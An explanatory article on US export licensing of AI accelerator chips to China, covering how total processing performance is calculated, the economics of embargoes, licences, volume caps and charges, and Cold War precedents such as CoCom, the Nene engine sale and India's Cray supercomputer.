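# Export licensing of AI accelerators: selling access at a price, allowing or denying it, and the Cold War precedents

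## AI accelerators, export licences and how chip performance is measured

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic used in training and running artificial intelligence (AI) models. American companies design most of the accelerators sold in the world, and the US government decides which foreign buyers may have the most capable ones. It does this through export licences, which permit particular exports that would otherwise be illegal. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues them. Traditionally, the government approved or denied applications without charging for approval. Since January 2026, it has imposed a 25 percent charge on certain accelerators bound for China, while still requiring official approval.

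Governments treat these chips as strategic partly because armed forces can use the same computing power that civilian firms buy. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) lists the military capabilities of US adversaries among the concerns behind the controls. The other reason is economic. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), also from the Service, reports that leaders in both the United States and China see semiconductors and AI as critical to future competitiveness.

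### What an accelerator does

Most of the computation in an AI model consists of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Each entry in the resulting matrix is a sum of products, so the basic step, called a multiply-accumulate, is to multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. A graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip first developed for drawing images, is far better suited to this work than an ordinary processor because it has thousands of small arithmetic units that perform these steps in parallel.

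In 2017 the American company NVIDIA introduced "tensor cores", circuits that handle a whole block of a matrix at once (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). With each tick of the chip's clock, the first version multiplied two four-by-four matrices and added a third. The result has 16 entries and each one needs four multiply-accumulates, so a single tensor core did 64 of them per tick. Later versions take larger blocks and shorter numbers. Halving the length of the numbers usually doubles the speed. A 16-bit number needs half the storage of a 32-bit one and less circuitry to process, and the loss of precision does little harm to AI models.

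Arithmetic speed sets only an upper limit on a chip's performance, because the processor also has to fetch data from the memory chips beside it. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between the two. NVIDIA's H200, the chip at the centre of the 2026 sales to China, can do 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second and read 4.8 trillion bytes a second. If it does fewer than about 206 operations on each byte it reads, some of its arithmetic units sit idle.

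Training a model usually meets that threshold, because the chip uses each number many times once it has fetched it. Generating text often doesn't, because the chip has to read the model's stored parameters again for each new fragment of a word. A model with 70 billion parameters of 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes, which an H200 can read at most 69 times a second. A single user therefore gets at most 69 fragments a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic. Operators reduce the problem by serving many users with each read, but SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200*, a page of chip specifications and benchmarks, still describes text generation as limited mostly by memory bandwidth.

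NVIDIA's H100 and H200 chips illustrate the size of the effect. NVIDIA lists the same arithmetic speed for eight-chip boards of each, but the H200 has nearly twice the memory and 1.4 times the bandwidth. NVIDIA reports, as a preliminary figure, that the H200 runs Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, 1.9 times as fast. The H200 handled 32 requests at a time in the test and the H100 handled 8, so much of the gain probably came from having room for more requests, and none of it came from faster arithmetic. Memory bandwidth has also grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. In NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that bandwidth took about 3.4 years to double, while 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years on average.

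The speed of the links between chips matters for a similar reason. The largest models do not fit on one chip, and training them on one would take far too long, so operators spread the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange partial results. An H200 can exchange data with nearby chips at 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink, NVIDIA's own connection, which is about seven times as fast as the standard connection inside a server. Chips on slow links spend more time waiting for data from each other, so the first US thresholds, in October 2022, covered link speed as well as arithmetic speed.

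NVIDIA dominates this market. Del Sozzo and colleagues put its share of data-centre GPU sales above 90 percent. Its main American rival, AMD, has nearly closed the gap in hardware, and its best chip of 2025 was 1.12 times as fast as NVIDIA's in 16-bit calculations. But NVIDIA's programming software, CUDA, is still more efficient and works with a wider range of other software, which makes customers slow to switch. Both companies design chips that others manufacture. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's accelerators, including NVIDIA's recent designs. An "American" accelerator may therefore go from a factory in Taiwan to a server assembler in a third country and then to its buyer without entering the United States, and a control that applied only at the US border would miss it.

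### How an export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Its 2026 rule on chips for China, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, lists the powers BIS derives from ECRA. BIS may keep a list of controlled items and require licences to export them from the United States, re-export them (ship them from one foreign country to another) or transfer them within a foreign country. ECRA also lets BIS change its rules without the advance notice and public comment that most US agencies must allow, and the 2026 rule took effect on the day it was published.

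Under the foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad can fall under US export controls if its maker used US technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some of these, so BIS can control chips exported from Taiwan.

A company that wants to sell an accelerator abroad first checks the Commerce Control List, which catalogues items that may need an export licence. Accelerators come under entry 3A090, which is printed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Paragraph a covers the most powerful chips, and paragraph b covers a band below them. A companion entry, 4A090, covers computers that contain these chips, so a seller cannot avoid the control by shipping them inside a server. Weaker chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as ordinary gaming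 cards, fall outside 3A090.

Whether a chip needs a licence also depends on which group BIS has placed the destination country in. China belongs to group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, and chips in both paragraphs need a licence to go there. In the February 2025 text, paragraph a required a licence for every country, which matched the global licensing framework of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The Trump administration later rescinded that rule, but the requirement for China did not depend on it.

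Some sales that would otherwise need a licence can go ahead under a licence exception, a standing permission for a defined class of exports. The exceptions for 3A090 are narrow, and the general one for low-value shipments does not apply. Two others, NAC and ACA, are specific to advanced computing and can cover powerful chips not meant for data centres, as well as the weaker data-centre chips in paragraph b. BIS can also approve a recipient in advance as a "validated end-user", so its suppliers don't have to apply for a licence for each sale.

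Other rules depend on who will use the item and for what. The best known is the Entity List, which names foreign companies and institutions that US officials believe are acting, or may act, against US national security or foreign policy. A sale to a listed company can need a licence even when the product is not powerful enough to fall under 3A090. BIS keeps another list for military end users, and another rule restricts exports for supercomputers and advanced chip-making. These controls depend heavily on what the exporter knows about its customer, and BIS expects companies to look for warning signs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) wrote a form for chip factories to use in vetting designers, which has questions about whether the customer lacks a website, whether the order is out of proportion to the customer's size, and whether the final destination is a freight forwarder.

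If no exception applies, the company submits an application that identifies the item, the parties and the intended use. BIS reviews it with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, and the agencies can approve it, approve it with conditions or deny it.

An exporter's chance of getting a licence depends on the licence review policy, the published standard by which officials judge applications. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse an application unless the applicant shows exceptional reasons. Under case-by-case review, they judge each application on its facts, with no presumption either way. The January 2026 rule changed only this standard, so exporting an H200 to China still required a licence. BIS moved applications for the H200 and chips of similar or lower performance from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided the exporter meets certain conditions.

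The softer policy covers exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. The presumption of denial still applies if a seller ships the same chip to China from a third country, or if a company headquartered in China wants the chip for a data centre outside China.

Companies are also more likely to apply for a licence when they face case-by-case review, so the Bureau of Industry and Security expected about 100 more applications a year from the January change. Counts of refused licences understate how much trade a presumption of denial prevents, because they leave out companies that never applied.

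### Total processing performance

To write a control list, officials need a number that separates the chips they want to control from the rest. For accelerators that number is total processing performance (TPP), which entry 3A090 defines as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulates, in trillions per second. The 2 in the TPP formula reflects manufacturers' practice of counting a multiply-accumulate as two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Data sheets already include that doubling, so TPP equals the advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. Because the formula includes bit length, a chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long has the same TPP in both formats. If TPP differs between formats, the highest value counts.

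Many accelerators can skip part of the work when the data contain enough zeros in the right pattern. This feature, called sparsity, doubles the speed, and manufacturers like to advertise the doubled figure. TPP uses the speed for "dense" data, without that shortcut, as Del Sozzo and colleagues explain. NVIDIA's *H200 GPU Datasheet* (2024) lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with a footnote that marks the figure as sparse. The dense speed is half that, 989.5 trillion, which multiplied by 16 bits gives a TPP of 15,832. The 8-bit figure gives the same result. The 64-bit figure, 67 trillion, gives only 4,288, so it does not count. Anyone who missed the footnote would get 31,664 and place the H200 well above the ceiling of 21,000 that BIS set for case-by-case review in January 2026.

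Products that share a chip name can also differ in TPP. NVIDIA's plug-in card version of the H200, the H200 NVL, runs more slowly and has a TPP of about 13,370.

AMD lists both dense and sparse speeds for its MI325X. The dense 16-bit speed is 1,307.4 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of 20,918, just under the January ceiling. For the B200, from NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation, Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA HGX B200 180GB 1000W GPU* lists a dense 16-bit speed of 2,250 trillion, which gives a TPP of 36,000. SemiAnalysis lists 4,500 trillion at 8 bits and 9,000 trillion at 4 bits, each of which also gives a TPP of 36,000.

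The H20 is a chip that NVIDIA cut down for the Chinese market. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* and TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* both put its 16-bit speed at 148 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of 2,368. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the B300, NVIDIA's top chip of 2025, has 23.6 times the TPP of the best chip then exportable to China. They list the B300's speed as 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, a TPP of 56,000. Dividing 56,000 by 23.6 gives about 2,373, which is consistent with the H20's TPP. TPP is usually calculated from 16-bit speed, but the B300's is calculated from 4-bit speed because its designers favoured 4-bit arithmetic. Its 16-bit speed would give a TPP of only 36,000.

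| Chip | Dense 16-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Chip-to-chip links (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 96 | 4.0 | 900 |
| NVIDIA H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 141 | 4.8 | 900 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307.4 | 20,918 | 256 | 6.0 | 896 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 180 | 7.7 | 1,800 |

TPP is a theoretical peak. Manufacturers calculate a chip's speed at a clock rate it can hold only briefly before it overheats, so real workloads run slower. This has little effect on comparisons between chips, because every maker does the same.

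A more serious weakness is that TPP does not account for memory. The H20 has about 15 percent of the H200's TPP but 83 percent of its memory bandwidth and the same link speed. In the earlier example of a 70-gigabyte model with a single user, the H20 could produce up to 57 fragments of text a second, compared with 69 for the H200. TPP is therefore a fair guide to how useful a chip is for training but a poor guide to how well it serves a finished model. BIS partly corrected for this in its January 2026 rule, which limits memory bandwidth as well as TPP. Entry 3A090 also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area, to catch small chips that a buyer could combine into a powerful system.

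Both measures describe a single chip, but a buyer's computing power also depends on how many chips it has. Seven H20s have a combined TPP of 16,576, slightly more than one H200. They can draw up to 2,800 watts, compared with 700 for the H200, and the buyer has to split the work among them. But a limit on each chip's performance does not stop a customer who is willing to pay for the extra chips and electricity.

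## Embargo, licence, volume cap and price: how the regimes differ

Once a government has used a performance threshold to define which chips it controls, it has four basic options for regulating their sale. It can forbid all sales (an embargo), let officials decide on each one (discretionary licensing), allow sales up to a total (a volume cap), or allow any sale on which someone pays a charge (priced access).

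To compare the regimes, suppose a chip sells for $30,000, foreign buyers want 100,000 at that price, and each $1,000 increase reduces demand by 5,000 chips.

### The four regimes

Under an embargo, the government chooses the goods and destinations and forbids every sale. In the example, buyers get no chips, although the keenest would pay almost $50,000 for one. Scarcity creates a possible profit of nearly $20,000 on that chip, which only a smuggler can collect. Officials need to know little about individual buyers, but they need to know where chips end up. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls rely on the ability to check on users after a sale, detect diversion through third countries and stop restricted parties from renting equivalent computing power. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities, a problem that also affects the other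 regimes.

Under discretionary licensing, officials approve or deny each application. The government sets the standard of review, while the market determines who applies and what approved buyers pay. If approvals are rare, a seller with a licence can charge more than it could in an open market and keep the difference. This regime requires officials to know the most about each sale. For the H200, the Bureau of Industry and Security asks about the customer's physical security, how the customer screens its own customers, and which remote users have ties to any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. Like an embargo, discretionary licensing is an allow-or-deny regime, in which the government takes no payment for approval.

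A volume cap fixes the total number of chips and leaves the market to determine who gets them and at what price. With a cap of 50,000 in the example, buyers bid the price up to $40,000. The extra $10,000 a chip, or $500 million in total, is a quota rent, the part of the price that exists only because of the limit. In *Economic Assessment of Auctioning Existing Import Quotas*, a Congressional Budget Office memorandum, Schwartz (1989) estimated the quota rent for cheese. Cheese cost $1.23 a pound in the United States and 93 cents on the world market, and the quota let in 240 million pounds a year, so the right to import it was worth about $70 million a year.

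Who keeps the rent depends on how the government hands out the rights. Governments often give export licences to companies in proportion to their past sales, according to *Administration of a Voluntary Export Restraint*, a textbook chapter. A company with 40 percent of past exports gets 40 percent of the licences and keeps the rent from them. If the government auctions the licences, it receives the rent itself. A cap above what buyers want creates no rent, and Schwartz thought American steel quotas at the time were probably that high. Officials who manage a cap need an accurate running count of exports and some idea of how much harm the total would do.

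Under priced access, the government sets a charge per chip, and buyers and sellers decide how many to trade. In the example, a $10,000 charge gives the same result as auctioning 50,000 licences: 50,000 sales, a price of $40,000 and $500 million for the government. To set the charge, officials need to know how much harm each chip does. If they are aiming at a particular quantity, they also need to know how buyers will respond. A charge alone takes no account of who the buyer is, and an army may be willing to pay more than a video company, which is a strong reason to require a licence as well.

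A cap and a charge have the same effect only if demand is known in advance. If buyers turn out to want 120,000 chips at the normal price, the cap keeps exports at 50,000 and the rent rises to $14,000 a chip. Under the charge, the price stays at $40,000 and exports rise to 70,000. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, restates the general result, which he published in 1974 and economists have mostly applied to pollution. A charge fixes the price but leaves the quantity uncertain, and a cap does the reverse. A cap is better when the harm from each additional unit rises steeply, as it might if a few thousand more chips completed a cluster big enough to train a leading model. A charge is better when each unit does about the same harm.

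Both calculations assume that the manufacturer keeps charging $30,000, which is doubtful because NVIDIA dominates the market. *The Case of the Vanishing Revenues* (Krishna 1989) examines a government that auctions import licences for a product made by a single foreign company. The company can capture the rent by raising its own price until a licence is worth nothing. In one example, with two markets of equal size and buyers who cut purchases by about 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in price, the licences sold for nothing unless the government cut imports to less than an eighth of their normal level. Uncertain demand gives a licence some value, so Krishna still expected real auctions to raise some money, but less than competitive models predict.

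By the same logic, if the United States auctioned chip licences to Chinese buyers, NVIDIA could raise its price and leave the government with little revenue. A percentage charge is harder to avoid this way because the payment rises with the price.

### Mixtures

Most policies combine these regimes. The January 2026 rule on chips for China has case-by-case review, a TPP ceiling, a memory bandwidth limit of 6,500 gigabytes a second and a volume cap. Under the cap, a seller's exports of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. The cap is measured in shipments in the explanatory part of the rule but in total TPP in the binding text, and the two measures would give different results if a seller exported a slower version than it sold at home.

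*Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the cap would allow about 900,000 H200s or their equivalent. But no seller is entitled to that many, because officials can refuse an application even when exports are far below the cap.

A separate presidential proclamation of 14 January set the price, a 25 percent import duty on chips with similar specifications (Covington, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy*, 2026). The proclamation exempts almost every domestic use, so in practice the duty falls on chips bound for customers abroad (Reason, 2026).

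Other rules vary the regime by destination. The AI Diffusion Rule divided the world into three tiers with different access to chips, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) recounts. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies requires suppliers to get a licence if the computing power provided to those companies exceeds a combined TPP of 12 million, equal to about 758 H200s. This threshold is not a volume cap, because officials can license more.

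A well-designed mixture of a price and a cap should in theory do at least as well as either alone, since each is a special case of the mixture, as Weitzman notes. But every added part requires more information and enforcement in practice.

### Hard cases

If the law requires a licence and officials refuse every application, buyers get as many chips as they would under an embargo. The legal form is still discretionary licensing, though, and officials could approve the next application without changing the rule. Applicants may also learn why they were refused, since ECRA, in the U.S. Code (2023), calls for openness about the reasons for a denial. It is clearest to classify such a regime by its legal form and describe its effect separately.

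The same approach works for a charge so high that nobody buys. In the example, a charge of $20,000 a chip ends all sales and so raises no money. The regime is still priced access, because a buyer who came to need the chip urgently enough could pay the charge and get it. Under an embargo, that buyer would have no lawful way to get one.

The US government might instead grant licences only if the buyer's country pledges to invest in the United States. Such a pledge is a price paid in kind, but priced access in the strict sense requires a payment to the government. A $1 billion pledge costs investors less than a $1 billion charge, because they own the data centres they build and may profit from them, but officials can't easily tell how much less.

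In March 2026 the Reuters reporters Alper and Nellis wrote that US officials drafting an export rule were considering whether to require investment in American AI data centres, or security guarantees, before a country could receive 200,000 chips or more. The Commerce Department said it wanted to build on its agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both of which had agreed to invest in the United States. It withdrew the draft the same month, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The two conditions were alternatives in the draft, but a security guarantee makes the export less dangerous, whereas the investment would be just as attractive to the United States if the chips were harmless.

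A licence can also be useless because the buyer's own government blocks the import. A sale then has to pass both countries' regimes, and the stricter one determines how much trade takes place. This is close to what happened in 2026. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that US licences were understood to allow each approved Chinese company up to 100,000 chips, and that most of these chips had to stay outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). When import permission is scarcer than export permission, it carries the rent, and China could collect that rent by selling the permission.

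The remaining case is a free licence for a chip that its maker has deliberately slowed down. The H20 is one example, and CSIS's *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?* explains that AMD designed similar chips to stay within the US limits. Because the government also sets no cap on volume, this is ordinary licensing. The buyer still has to pay for extra chips and electricity to make up for the slower speed. A charge transfers money from the buyer or seller to the government, but nobody receives what the buyer loses from the slowdown. That loss may suit a government trying to hold back a rival.

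### What a charge is for

A charge can serve three purposes, each calling for a different rate. One is to raise revenue. In an exchange with Rostoum for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Cytera argued that China would develop its own chips anyway, so the United States might as well collect some money for its taxpayers in the meantime. In the example, a charge of $10,000 raises the most revenue, $500 million. With a higher charge, the government would lose more from the drop in sales than it gained on the remaining ones.

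A charge can also be meant to reduce the quantity sold. At $16,000 per chip, it would cut sales to 20,000 chips and raise $320 million. If sales fell to zero, the charge would fully achieve this aim, but a government that had budgeted for the revenue would receive none.

A charge can also make buyers and sellers pay for the harm their trade does to others. The economist Arthur Pigou popularised this idea in 1920, and economists later applied it widely to pollution. If each exported chip did $4,000 worth of harm, the charge would be $4,000 and buyers would take 80,000 chips. That would also raise $320 million, so it is impossible to tell which purpose a charge serves from its revenue alone.

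Such a charge discourages sales that are worth less than the harm they cause, but it does not repair any harm until the government spends the money on a remedy. Cytera suggested investing it in defence, or in industries where China is ahead, such as drones. Whether that could make up for a rival's gain in computing power may depend on what the rival does with the chips.

### Processing fees and charges on value

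A processing fee pays for the review of an application, so it normally depends on the cost of that review and is due whether or not the licence is granted. A charge on value rises with the size of the sale and is due only if the sale goes ahead. AsiaOne reports that NVIDIA sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. A 25 percent charge on that amount would be $600 million, far more than reviewing the applications could plausibly cost.

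The distinction matters legally because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, while the government may charge for permits and related costs, as TechTarget notes. In August 2025, NVIDIA and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China, which the Tax Policy Center called effectively an export tax.

American statutes treat fees differently for different kinds of exports. ECRA bars any fee for the "submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. This clearly covers a processing fee, but less clearly covers a charge on an approved sale. Arms exporters, by contrast, must register with the government and pay a registration fee under a separate part of the U.S. Code. The January 2026 rule also requires chip exporters to use an independent testing laboratory, which may earn only its testing fee from the export. That fee is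 payment for a service rather than for the government's permission.

Despite its name, a licence fee can be a way of controlling trade. Marshall (1976), in *Algonquin Case*, wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that the president could use licence fees as well as quotas to restrict oil imports under Section 232, a law on imports that threaten national security. The Export Administration Act of 1979, reproduced in the *2015 US Code* (2015), likewise allowed "export license fees" as part of its controls on goods in short supply.

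### The main regimes since 1950

CoCom, in the first row, was the committee through which Western states coordinated their controls on sales to communist countries.

| Regime | Type | Volume limit | Payment | Who could keep the scarcity profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1950–1994 | Embargo list with licensed exceptions | No general cap | None | Licensed sellers |
| US chip controls on China, October 2022 and October 2023 | Licensing, mostly with a presumption of denial | None | None | Licensed sellers |
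| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (not enforced) | Licensing in three tiers | Caps for the middle tier | None | Licensed sellers |
| H20 restriction, April 2025 | Licensing, in effect an embargo | None | None | No lawful seller |
| H20 arrangement, August 2025 | Licensing with priced access | None | 15 percent of revenue | Sellers and the US government |
| Saudi and Emirati agreements, 2025 | Licensing with a price in kind | Set case by case | Investment pledges | Sellers and recipients of the investment |
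| H200 rule and import duty, January 2026 | Case-by-case licensing with priced access | 50 percent of US shipments | 25 percent import duty | Sellers and the US government |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Licensing above 12 million TPP | None | None | Licensed suppliers and data centres |

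## Cold War licensing of computers to rivals and allies

Western governments coordinated the licensing of computer sales to their rivals through CoCom from 1950 to 1994, and by the 1970s computers made up a large share of the exports it approved. The United States also used computer licences to bargain with friendly countries and, at least once, to punish the Soviet Union. Britain provided the first lesson about selling advanced technology to a rival, before CoCom existed.

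### The Nene engines

In 1946 Britain agreed to sell Rolls-Royce jet engines to the Soviet Union. Soviet designers badly needed them because the captured German engines used in the first jet from the Mikoyan-Gurevich (MiG) design bureau were not good enough for the bureau's next fighter, the MiG-15. Britain needed export income after the war. Prime Minister Clement Attlee was also keen to improve relations with Moscow, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Jet That Shocked the West*.

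The sale later caused an argument in Parliament, FlightGlobal reported. R. A. Low, a junior minister, said that Britain had sent 35 Nene and 30 Derwent engines between 1946 and 1948, though an earlier official answer had given 25 Nenes. He estimated that Britain had been about five years ahead in jet engines in 1946. By July 1948 the Soviet Union had a Nene-powered MiG-15 prototype. By October 1949 the aircraft had reached fighter squadrons, and Soviet factories were making an almost exact copy of the engine. MiG-15s then fought American jets in the Korean War.

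The Minister of Supply estimated that Britain lost about two years of its lead. Most of the damage came from giving away the design, which Soviet engineers could copy from a handful of engines. If sales had been capped at ten engines, Britain would probably have lost nearly as much of its lead. A charge on each engine would have raised some revenue without preventing the copying.

### The 1949 Act, the Battle Act and CoCom

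The US Congress gave presidents temporary powers over exports during the Second World War and kept extending them until it passed the Export Control Act of 1949, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The act let the president restrict exports for reasons of national security, foreign policy or short supply at home.

American controls would have achieved little if European firms had filled the orders instead, so the United States pressed its allies to adopt similar rules. CoCom began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members and had 15 by 1953, including Japan and West Germany. The fullest official account of how it worked is *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of a 1979 study by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress. CoCom had no treaty and probably no written agreement, and its members had no legal duty to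 obey its decisions. They kept its proceedings secret, partly because some governments might have had to leave if their voters had found out how it worked.

American aid held CoCom together at first. In 1949 US aid to Western Europe came to almost $6.3 billion, more than three times the region's $1.8 billion of trade with Eastern Europe. The Battle Act of 1951 provided for the United States to cut off aid to any country that sold restricted goods to communist states, but no president ever did so. The act allowed aid to continue if stopping it would clearly harm US security. The United States could also approve an ally's sale through CoCom, which gave the president grounds to continue aid. The threat weakened as aid fell, and by 1955 Western Europe's trade with the East was worth more than the aid.

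CoCom kept one list for weapons, one for nuclear items and one for industrial goods with military uses. The industrial list had three parts. Members agreed not to sell items on the first part without CoCom's permission. They could sell each item on the second part up to a fixed number or value. They only had to watch how the buyer used items on the third part and report the sale. The first part, the embargo list, grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. By July 1958 it was down to 118, because tensions had eased and European governments wanted more trade. It stood at around 150 in the 1970s.

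### Exceptions

A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item applied to its own government, which took the request to CoCom. Delegates met weekly in Paris to consider these requests. Approval had to be unanimous, so one government could block a sale by another country's firm, but most requests succeeded.

| Year | Requests considered | Approved | Disapproved | Withdrawn | Still pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
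| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 | 12 | 16 | 109 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 1,646 | 22 | 36 | 94 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 884 | 36 | 36 | 101 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 | 31 | 44 | 176 |

These counts make CoCom look more permissive than it was. In 1976 companies withdrew only 36 requests, but those were worth $187 million, more than the $162 million of exports that CoCom approved. Some firms presumably withdrew because they expected a refusal, and others never submitted a request.

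The United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases that CoCom turned down in 1977. It also made about half of all requests, more than any other country, because American firms led the world in computers and were sometimes the only supplier. The value of approved computer exports rose from $21 million in 1971 to $168 million in 1977.

Delay was a bigger complaint than refusal. CoCom's rules called for a decision in 18 days, with extensions, and the United States broke them more than any other member. Some of its officials did not know the deadlines existed. Washington also required a licence whenever a foreign firm wanted to re-export American goods, so a French company could need American permission twice, once through CoCom and once under US law. German officials found the process slow, unpredictable and poorly coordinated, and French officials suspected that the delays gave American companies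 an advantage over competitors. OTA also recorded a simpler explanation, that the American review system was too cumbersome to work faster.

A government could also overrule CoCom by declaring that its national interest required a sale. Members had done this only about 12 times in 30 years, according to a State Department official. Governments more often kept awkward cases away from CoCom.

### How politics changed the rules

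The rules for China shifted with American foreign policy. During the Korean War, CoCom members set up a separate committee for China and applied stricter limits to China than to the Soviet Union. They dropped this "China differential" in 1957, but the United States kept a stricter policy on computers until 1974, when a presidential directive, National Security Decision Memorandum 247, ended it. The directive's text is in a declassified CIA file, *Soviet Clandestine Collection of Embargoed Technology* (1976).

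The same memorandum loosened the rules for all communist countries, in keeping with détente, the easing of relations with Moscow in the 1970s. It raised the ceiling for simplified approval from a processing rate of 8 million bits per second to 32 million. CoCom would automatically approve a sale below the ceiling after 28 days if the buyer signed a promise of peaceful use and allowed access to the computer. The seller also had to visit the computer every month, or every quarter for a weaker machine, and report on its use. Officials reviewed more powerful computers case by case and could approve them only for "demonstrably peaceful applications". The factories and know-how for making computers stayed under much tighter control.

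Officials soon made exceptions. In October 1976 President Ford approved the sale of a Control Data Corporation computer to China. His national security adviser acknowledged in writing that the terms did not meet the required safeguards or the rule that China and the Soviet Union be treated the same. The Secretary of State had concluded that the sale served American foreign policy, and the Secretary of Defense accepted it on condition that the seller take special measures to detect and discourage misuse.

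In October 1974 an American review board asked the Pentagon to study what safeguards could work for three big computer systems that companies wanted to sell to the Soviet Union. The last was an IBM proposal for the Soviet state travel agency, according to the Department of Defense's *INTOURIST Reservation System* (1975).

In 1977 the Carter administration refused to let Control Data sell Moscow a $13 million Cyber 76 for a weather-forecasting project sponsored by the United Nations. Control Data had offered to have its own staff tend the machine and to program it to raise an alarm if anyone tried to change its task. According to Time, Pentagon scientists objected because the American military already used an earlier model, the Cyber 74, to interpret satellite data and decipher intercepted codes. Their objection was to the computer's capability, and it would have applied regardless of relations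 between the two governments. This refusal is often cited with a second one as an example of political punishment, but only the second was.

In 1978, after Soviet courts sentenced several dissidents, Carter cancelled the sale of a $6.8 million Sperry Univac computer to TASS, the Soviet state news agency. Time's *Is trade a good weapon?* describes the cancellation as a response to the sentences. Some people also had security worries about the machine, and an industry source in *Sperry Univac Computers Might Carry News of Moscow Olympics* feared that the Soviet military could adapt such message-switching systems for its own communications. The administration was split over the cancellation. National Security Adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski thought that withholding technology could win concessions, while Commerce Secretary Juanita Kreps thought it would cost American firms sales without helping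 the dissidents. One official doubted that Moscow would free anyone "over a computer that they could buy from the French". A French firm did get the contract, and Carter reversed his policy in April 1979.

By the 1980s China had easier terms than the Soviet Union. The National Academies examined a sample of American licence applications and found that two-thirds were for items that any CoCom member could ship to China without asking the others. Time reported that in January 1993, five days before leaving office, President George H. W. Bush went ahead with plans to sell China a Cray supercomputer over the objections of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. China said it would use the machine only for weather forecasting.

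### India's Cray computers

India was neither an American ally nor an enemy. It bought most of its weapons from the Soviet Union, had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It also depended on the monsoon, which its forecasters could not predict well. When Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi asked the United States for a supercomputer, he treated the answer as a measure of American trust, according to a declassified CIA assessment.

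Negotiators spent a year deadlocked over safeguards. American officials wanted their own people to operate the computer and be able to inspect it without warning, which India considered an infringement of its sovereignty. By December 1986 the two sides had a tentative deal, and the United States was widely thought to have dropped both demands, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*.

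India wanted the two-processor Cray X-MP/24 but in October 1987 accepted the single-processor X-MP/14 for $20 million. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* called the deal the first American sale of such an advanced computer to a non-Western country. Natwar Singh, a foreign affairs minister, told the upper house of India's parliament, the Rajya Sabha (1987), that the smaller machine met India's needs and that its processor was identical to those in the larger one. The weather centre in New Delhi, NCMRWF, dedicated the computer in March 1989.

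The safeguards were stricter than the 1986 reports had suggested. High fences and layers of armed guards surrounded the building, and only Cray employees and American citizens could enter the computer room, according to ThePrint's *Indian-born scientist wrote to Obama on fossil fuel lobby*. Its account comes largely from Jagdish Shukla, the meteorologist who set up the system and the only person of Indian origin allowed in. Martin and Raghuram (1996) report in *Fray over Cray* that the computer remained under direct American security until 1994.

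Some evidence suggests that the safeguards worked. Indian newspapers complained in 1992 that guards had turned away aeronautical engineers who wanted to use the machine for urgent calculations on a combat aircraft and missiles. According to Auerbach's *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (1993), Cray officials cited these complaints as evidence that the safeguards planned for a second Indian computer would have prevented misuse.

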